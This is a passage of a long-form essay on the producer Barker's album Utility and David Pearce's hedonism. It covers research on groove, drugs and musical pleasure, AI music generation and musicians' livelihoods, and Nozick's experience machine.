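The kick drum also affects whether people want to move. In *Syncopation, Body-Movement and Pleasure in Groove Music* (Witek, Clarke and colleagues, 2014), 66 people listened online to fifty 16-second drum patterns that differed in syncopation, which shifts the emphasis away from the strong beats. People felt the most pleasure and the strongest desire to move when syncopation was moderate. Syncopation accounted for about 35% of the variation between patterns in the average desire to move, and 43% of the variation in pleasure.

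This counts against a plain thud on every beat, but even more against losing the beat, because the least syncopated patterns made people want to move more than the most syncopated ones did. *Groove strength is associated with cortical β suppression and tapping stability*, a newer experiment with 28 people, found that ratings of the urge to move were slightly lower for simple rhythms than for medium ones, and far lower for highly syncopated rhythms. A rhythm can only break listeners' expectations if they can still tell where the beat is, which may be why "Posmean" needed its tick. Later studies have repeated the 2014 finding with piano rhythms as well as drums, according to *Embodied groove–synchrony model*, although *Exploring differences between groove and catchiness* notes that one study has partly challenged it. Low bass sounds also influence the urge to move, so some of the kick's effect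 may not depend on habit.

Witek and colleagues question explanations that rely on surprise, because a looped rhythm should soon stop surprising anyone. They suggest that syncopation instead prompts dancers to supply the beat by moving. Barker's pulses might work the same way, and would then suit keen dancers better than people waiting for a signal. But Witek's volunteers rated short drum loops at a computer, and none of these experiments studied people dancing in a club.

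Whether one pleasure is worth less than another also depends partly on values. Under the utilitarianism that Barker was about to take up, the rush from a returning kick drum counts as much as any other equally pleasant moment. His better objection is that the DJ is manipulating people.

### From Debiasing to Utility

Barker discovered *The Hedonistic Imperative* after *Debiasing*. He already thought of music as a series of decisions, but had no purpose to guide them. He found one in Pearce's book, and at each stage in the studio he began to ask whether what he had just done reduced pain and increased pleasure. If it hadn't, he took a step back and tried something else. He also liked how confidently Pearce dealt with objections, and wanted his own work to have the same "zero gravity feeling".

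For "Gradients Of Bliss" and "Models Of Wellbeing", Barker experimented with using no sharp sounds. He also reopened old projects, some as far back as 2006, and muted the kick and other layers until only the good parts were left. He worried that an album made to please would turn out "too sickly sweet". Ostgut Ton released the nine-track *Utility* on 6 September 2019.

Barker titled the tracks on *Utility* after making the music, using notes on ideas that had fed into the whole record. He says that almost any of them could have been called "Paradise Engineering". The reviewer for the Canadian magazine Exclaim!, however, took "Hedonic Treadmill" as a musical illustration of its title, writing that it resolves at its end "as the namesake would suggest". The label, Ostgut Ton, begins its notes for the record with a line from Pearce but calls it "by no means a concept album".

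Barker didn't write "Die-Hards Of The Darwinian Order" for the album. He had made it earlier as a technical exercise in imitating a live band with synthesizers. He thought it didn't belong because it was sombre and had a kick drum, but the label manager, Alex Samuels, wanted it as a contrast to so much positivity. Barker gave in and named it after Pearce's phrase for people who insist that pleasure requires pain, "because that was what I felt like he was". He told Samuels this, and Samuels took the criticism. Their dispute repeats Bastian's argument with Pearce about contrast, applied to a track list. But a sombre track needn't be painful to hear, so even if the album needed contrast, it wouldn't follow that pleasure requires pain.

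Barker named the track "Hedonic Treadmill" because he thought it was stuck on one, unable to push the level up. He put it with the tracks that "didn't work", but other people kept playing it and found things in it that he hadn't intended. He concluded that there is no "universal pleasure sense". This is a problem for a utilitarian producer, who has to make music for everyone but can only consult his own feelings in the studio. Trying out tracks on a dance floor helps a little, but it only measures the pleasure of people who like going to clubs.

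Barker also hoped that music could raise "the general level of happiness up a notch". Pearce's account of the hedonic treadmill implies that no record could do that for long. Barker seems to accept this when he calls social and cultural nudges a stopgap until people can change human nature "on a molecular level". Pearce suggests a more modest benefit, that people who look after their mental health, through music among other things, are better able to help others.

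### Whether music should be happy

Pearce says music should be happy and elicit "something that's purely good", although he knows some people enjoy sad music and admits "it's complicated". Barker doesn't object to dark subjects, but he thinks words and ideas explore them better than sound does, and that sound works best when it's meant to evoke joy.

There is some evidence that happy music gets people moving. *Is happier music groovier?* describes a study in which Burger and colleagues asked people to move to songs that expressed different emotions. They found that happier music went with more complex movement. But people can enjoy a song without wanting to dance to it, and a song can express grief without making its listener grieve. If someone loves listening to a lament, the experience has a pleasant hedonic tone.

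Sad music that people enjoy is fine by Pearce's own standard, and a taste for laments could survive in his paradise as easily as a taste for Mozart. The case against sad music is stronger when the music deepens a low mood. Pearce's rule makes sense as a description of what he likes, but it would be a poor rule for what everyone should listen to.

### Music or prose as a picture of paradise

Pearce told Barker that music can "evoke paradise better, at least for many people, than prose". Barker agreed that music has an advantage because people can appreciate it without effort, whereas they have to read Pearce's work. Music can produce a good feeling more directly than an essay about genes, but *Utility* has no words apart from its titles, so it can't as easily convey what the feeling is about.

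Exclaim!'s reviewer wrote that the album conveys its message of transhumanist optimism "without the need for words at all", but the review relies on Pearce's phrases and the press release to explain that message. A Resident Advisor review found the "machine-led concepts" in the titles remote from the music, which it described as "human, warm and effortless". Someone who heard the album without its titles might well feel hopeful, but could not tell from the music that Barker had been reading about abolishing suffering in animals.

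Pearce encourages listeners to conjure up their own vision of paradise, and music without words suits this because it doesn't impose anyone else's. However, one listener may imagine redesigned minds while another imagines a beach. Barker used the titles to narrow this down, hoping that people would "plug some of the terms into a search engine" and get lost in what they found. The music would make them curious, and they would learn about the ideas by reading Pearce.

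Music also cannot give anyone a sample of the bliss Pearce has in mind, which present brains cannot feel. At best it can bring on a peak experience of the kind people have today. Near the end of the episode, Pearce asks listeners to recall the most sublime experience of their lives and then imagine life being far better than that all the time. A track might help them recall the experience, but they need his words to know that they should imagine something better.

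### Barker's work since Utility

In 2019 Barker was already wary of becoming "the no-kick-drum guy". He brought the kick back on the EP *Unfixed* (2023). Resident Advisor's *Barker* describes the EP's drums as heavy and distorted. One track is called "Golden Hammer", another name for Kaplan's law of the instrument.

The pandemic cancelled the year of touring planned after *Utility*, and Ostgut Ton went on hold. At one socially distanced show, Barker and two other musicians were not allowed to make people dance, so they avoided the usual cues. When Berghain became a temporary art gallery, he installed a mechanical piano in one of its toilets. It played every note at the same length and strength, in an attempt to combine harmony with equality.

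*Stochastic Drift* came out on Smalltown Supersound in April 2025. It collects eight tracks Barker made over about five years, more or less in the order he made them. "There's no definitive text that influenced what I was doing," he told McKinney. He struggled at first to accept a record without a governing idea, but came to see it as a diary. The single "Reframing" is named after the psychological technique of finding a positive way to interpret a situation. In Pitch Perfect PR's press text for the album, Barker talks of trying to see every change as "a potential positive".

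He still plays in clubs, but told McKinney that he now finds other problems more satisfying than how to make people dance. The album begins with deliberate, angular rhythms and ends with a track that he says "doesn't repeat and can't be counted out" (quoted in Flow State's *Barker*).

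## What art is for when suffering is gone and machines compose

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Barker says a gallery would throw out a painter who admitted "I just wanted it to be pretty", though he can't see what greater purpose a picture could have. He thinks the art world treats happiness and joy as "swear words", and before *Utility* came out he worried that people would find an album made to please them shallow. Perry suggests that artists may feel insecure about work that offers only sensual pleasure, and that people who chase happiness directly often fail to get it.

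If art exists to give pleasure, artists could be replaced by neuroscientists who learn to intensify enjoyment directly in the brain, or by software that writes better songs. Barker raises both possibilities himself and says he won't be offended "if the answer is bye, bye".

### Above five stars

Pearce rates his music collection from one to five stars, and asks what a six would be like, or a hundred. He thinks neuroscientists may one day isolate the molecular basis of musical bliss and amplify it, making music "orders of magnitude richer" than anything people can experience today. He says listeners would keep their critical judgement because their enjoyment would still come in degrees, which he calls gradients of bliss.

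How much else they would keep depends on what amplifying means. Here are some invented scores for one person's pleasures, with zero as neutral:

| Experience | Today | Everything raised by 10 | Only music multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song they can't stand | −1 | +9 | −10 |
| A passable record | +1 | +11 | +10 |
| Their favourite record | +4 | +14 | +40 |
| Dinner with friends | +5 | +15 | +5 |

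The person ranks the three pieces of music in the same order in every column, so they would still be a competent critic. But in the last column they would rather hear their favourite record than have dinner with friends, and a bad song in a shop has become an ordeal. Pearce wants to preserve most of people's preferences. To do that, engineers would have to amplify other pleasures as well as music, and either leave displeasure unchanged or remove it.

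Researchers have already changed how much people enjoy music, though by far less than Pearce has in mind. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, gave 27 people a different pill in each of three sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine's action; and a placebo. The volunteers heard some of their favourite songs and pop songs the researchers had picked. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased their pleasure and their motivation to hear the music again, while risperidone reduced both.

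This is good evidence for Pearce's basic idea, because the songs stayed the same and only the listeners' brain chemistry changed. But the experiment tested single doses, so it doesn't show that anyone could keep the extra pleasure. Ferreri told Dolan (2019), in *Listening to the music you love*, that "we cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure". Hess, in *Coachella*, adds that levodopa would probably make a festival-goer sick, and that its long-term risks include movement problems and addictive behaviour.

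The results for opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, are less consistent. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (2017), Mallik, Chanda and Levitin gave 15 people naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and had them move a slider to show their pleasure as they listened to music. Average pleasure fell from 6.33 out of 10 on placebo to 5.78 on naltrexone for music they had chosen themselves, and from 3.29 to 2.92 for neutral music, though the second drop was small enough to be chance. The choice of music mattered over five times as much as the drug, and the gap between favourite and neutral music hardly changed, going from 3.04 to 2.86. This pattern looks more like the second column of the table, in reverse, than the third, but 15 people are too few to be sure.

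Two later experiments found no such drop. *'Defrosting' music chills with naltrexone* (Laeng, Garvija and colleagues, 2021) used the same dose and had people rate their pleasure by moving their eyes along a scale. Naltrexone left the ratings unchanged, but the listeners' pupils were smaller during chills, the shivers some people get at the best moments in a song. *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure* (Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 people on naltrexone, on a placebo and on oxycodone, a painkiller that stimulates opioid receptors. Neither drug changed how much pleasure people reported, how many chills they had or what they would pay for a song. The only difference was that their skin sweated more at pleasurable moments on oxycodone than on naltrexone.

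People who felt dizzy or sick in that experiment also liked the music less. Mild side effects could therefore explain the half-point drop that Mallik and colleagues found, especially as four of their volunteers had withdrawn after bad reactions to naltrexone. Still, opioids do seem to play some part in musical pleasure. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, a brain-scanning study, found that the opioid system responded to music people enjoyed, and that the response in one reward region was related to how many chills they had. But even if opioids are involved, raising their activity might not increase the pleasure.

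None of these experiments could have recorded a response above the top of its scale. Mas-Herrero and colleagues gave people four buttons, with the highest for chills, so anyone who felt something beyond chills would have pressed the same button. A drug could give people chills more often without giving them anything stronger. That would still be progress of a kind, since Pearce says he rarely gets the tingle up the spine that music gives at its best.

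Psychedelics have larger effects, at least on emotion. *Flicker light stimulation enhances the emotional response to music* compares flashing lights with an earlier LSD experiment. Average ratings of emotional arousal from music rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with LSD, and from 0.54 to 0.63 with the lights. Arousal isn't the same as pleasure, and everyone in the LSD experiment took the drug in the second session, so the order may explain some of the increase. Even taken at face value, the LSD increase is about 40%, while an increase of one order of magnitude would be 900%.

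Pearce would prefer to change the listener permanently, and some work on depression comes closer to that. Shukuroglou and colleagues scanned patients before and after treatment with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms (*Changes in music-evoked emotion and ventral striatal functional connectivity after psilocybin therapy*). After treatment, music made the patients feel less sad and more peaceful, and those who had regained more of their capacity for pleasure tended to enjoy the music more. The trial had only 19 patients and no comparison group, according to the review *Psychedelic Therapy and the Role of Music*. The patients were also recovering an ordinary pleasure that depression had taken away, which may be much easier than raising pleasure above the normal range.

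There may be no single control for beauty either. *Neural correlates of visual aesthetic appreciation* reports that passing a weak current through the left front of people's heads for 20 minutes made them like figurative pictures more, but not abstract ones. *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* reports that stimulating the same area did not change people's taste in music.

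Perry would also like to add new senses. He calls it a "happy cosmic accident" that humans find beauty in vibrating air, and wonders whether touch could carry as much structure as music, or whether people could have arts for senses that don't exist yet. Touch is more plausible because it already has rhythm, and people could learn to expect a pattern on the skin and enjoy having it broken. Barker speculates that a cathedral's echo moves people because their ancestors sheltered in caves. If he is right, some of the pleasure of sound depends on associations from that history. A new sense would start with none, so engineers would have to supply them too. Pearce says the subject of posthuman art leaves him "floundering".

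### Whether musicians become redundant

In 2020, Perry expected AI to model people's musical preferences very well within a few years, and eventually to make better music than any human. Barker thought this would probably happen in his lifetime. He knew of software, probably AIVA, that was trained on Bach, Beethoven and Mozart and produced convincing imitations. He imagined a successor that would analyze his music library and compose things he might like, perhaps giving him a sensation that no human musician could.

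Barker partly welcomed this because he dislikes the vagueness of the creative process, but he worried about who would control it. "I don't fear the technology," he said. "I fear what we, in our unmodified state, might do with it." This is his old complaint about DJs on a larger scale. A DJ who wants to keep people drinking has to use tricks that work on a whole room, while a system that composes for one listener could learn which tricks work on that person. It would need the same knowledge to comfort someone as to keep them listening, so people couldn't judge whether to trust it by how well it works.

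Music generators have since improved a lot, and services such as Suno now turn a typed request into a finished song with vocals. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer published a survey by the pollster Ipsos, in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and tried to tell which were AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% got at least one wrong. Someone tossing a coin for each track would do so 87.5% of the time, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, but it does suggest that most people can't hear the difference.

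Few people chose to listen to the results, however. Deezer said at the time that it received 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all the music delivered to it, but that they accounted for only 0.5% of streams. It judged up to 70% of those streams to be fraudulent, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties, so real people listening to AI music could have made up as little as 0.15% of all streams. These figures are a year old and come from one company, but they show that supply far exceeded demand. A song that passes for human work also falls well short of Barker's test, which was whether a machine could give him something humans can't.

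Musicians could lose money long before a machine passes that test. Advertisers who need background music may not care who made it, as long as it is cheap and suitable. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecast in a December 2024 study that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC represents the people who stand to lose, and its figure is a forecast, not a measurement of lost income. The figure also leaves out much of what a DJ like Barker earns, because clubs pay for his presence as well as the sound.

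Barker compares musicians to portrait painters when the camera arrived and did in an instant what took them days. After 1839, photographers took over most of the trade in cheap likenesses, and some painters of miniatures became photographers. Others kept painting for clients who wanted a painting. The comparison is encouraging only for musicians whose listeners care that a person made the music, and it is discouraging for the rest. It is also limited, because a photographer still had to be in the room with the sitter, while a listener can get a song from a machine without a musician.

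### Making music and sharing it

Barker says he might still make music for his own pleasure if nobody needed it any more. Discovering that making music and sharing it are separate was important to him. A producer may spend a happy month on a track, then decide it was a failure because hardly anyone played it, even though that didn't make the month any less enjoyable. Barker describes this as the "remembering self" overruling the "experiencing self", terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

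Barker is less sure he would have any reason to share the music. In a world with no struggles to express and no wrongs to right, the only reason he could find was the basic pleasure of making it. He likes to think he would gladly accept redundancy, with his "P45 from David Pearce" (the form British employers give to departing staff), because a world that didn't require music would already be a better place.

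Barker concedes too much here. Pearce's future still contains better and worse experiences, so a musician could still make a friend's evening better. Sharing music would lose its purpose only if relieving suffering were the only good music could do, or if machines always did the rest better. Even then, people might share songs because they like doing things for one another, just as they cook for each other when a restaurant would do it better.

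Making music is harder to separate from sharing it today, when sharing it often pays for the time to make it. Losing an audience to a machine wouldn't spoil Barker's enjoyment in the studio, but he might need another job and have fewer hours to spend there. His calm about redundancy makes most sense in a world that has ended both suffering and the need to earn a living.

Pearce wonders aloud when the last professional musician will retire and when the last philosophers will be "pensioned off", then answers the P45 joke with "Oh, no". But he also expects musicians to put the technology inside themselves, using brain chips that would give them their own narrow superintelligence, meaning superhuman ability in a particular field such as composing. He thinks digital computers will remain tools because they will never "wake up" and so will never experience music.

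The chip would make Barker a better composer, but listeners might still not need him. If the same software could write the same song on its own, someone who only wanted the song could leave Barker out. This holds even if Pearce is right about consciousness, since a song can be wonderful to hear when its composer felt nothing. But if he is right, machines playing to each other would get no pleasure from the music, so conscious listeners would still be necessary.

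Perry points out that many guests on the podcast disagree with Pearce about machine consciousness. Functionalists, for instance, hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. On their view, machines might one day make music for their own pleasure, as Barker would.

### Meaningless euphoria

The transcript credits Pearce with saying that "a sense of purpose in your pleasure elevates the sensation somewhat", but the line sounds more like Barker, who had said earlier that he was striving for a purpose in the pleasure he got from music. Perry replies that people on MDMA would disagree. Barker admits that he knows "the pleasure of essentially meaningless euphoria", which he pictures as jumping up and down on a dance floor. He has read that happiness is a balance of pleasure and purpose, but thinks it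 is worth exploring whether people need the purpose.

Pearce thinks people could have both happiness and meaning. As people get happier, he says, everything seems more meaningful to them, so superhuman bliss would bring superhuman significance. People could "tweak the dials" to choose pure bliss or bliss combined with intense motivation. He acknowledges that the link can go wrong, as in mania, when some people come to believe they are God.

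Someone with mania who believes he is God may feel that his every act has cosmic importance, but he is mistaken. Drugs can produce the feeling as well. In *The Meaning-Enhancing Properties of Psychedelics and Their Mediator Role in Psychedelic Therapy*, Hartogsohn (2018) reviews evidence that psychedelics make things seem more significant, and argues that this may help explain their effects on therapy, creativity and mystical experience. A heightened sense of meaning can evidently be useful, but a pill that makes a doorknob seem profound doesn't make it profound. Pearce's claim about the feeling may well be true, but a person could feel that life was full of meaning while doing nothing that mattered, and his argument doesn't address this.

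### The experience machine

One of the tracks on *Utility* is called "Experience Machines", after a thought experiment in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He argues that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

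A musician in the machine could make music but not share it. Barker could spend years in the tank composing, and he might actually enjoy it and even write good music, but the thousand delighted people he seemed to play it to would not be real.

If people refuse the machine for other reasons, we learn little about the value of reality from their refusal. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested one such reason in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine, then to choose between staying and returning to real life. He told some students nothing about their real lives, told others that they were really prisoners, and told others that they were really rich artists in Monaco. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers asked people a version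 of Nozick's original question, then asked them about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences.

| Choice | Machine | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in for life (Weijers) | 16% | 84% |
| Already plugged in, real life not described (De Brigard) | 46% | 54% |
| Already plugged in, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 87% | 13% |
| Already plugged in, really a rich artist (De Brigard) | 50% | 50% |
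| Choosing for the stranger (Weijers) | 45% | 55% |

De Brigard concludes that people largely prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. The difference between the first two rows fits this, although it comes from two separate studies. Another problem, which Weijers found, is that many people who refused the machine gave reasons the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

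These results weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. The stranger has no single status quo to prefer, and Weijers told people to assume that the machine worked perfectly and to ignore effects on others. If only pleasure counted, everyone should have chosen the machine for him, but just over half chose reality. The prisoner case shows that people will give up reality to avoid something bad enough, but they could still value reality when they do.

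Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can try to explain away the remaining preference for reality. *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), by the philosopher Matthew Silverstein, argues that people come to want real achievements because pursuing them usually leads to happiness, and that the desire persists even in the one imaginary case where it doesn't. That may be where the desire comes from, but Pearce similarly holds that pleasure and pain exist because they helped genes spread, and he doesn't think this makes them matter less. So a hedonist needs another reason to dismiss the desire for reality but not the desire for pleasure.

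Pearce can accept much of Nozick's point, because his own plan doesn't put anyone in a tank. People with higher set points would have real friends and play to real crowds. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, and more willing still to take one that improved how well they functioned overall. The genetic changes Pearce proposes are closer to the second pill.

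Dials that adjust the sense of meaning are a harder problem. If engineers turned it up equally for everything, a producer might feel that a track he had thrown together and played to no one mattered immensely. He would be living in the real world but still be wrong about his place in it. To avoid this, his sense of meaning would have to vary with what he had actually done, just as his pain signals, or whatever replaced them, would have to respond to a real burn.
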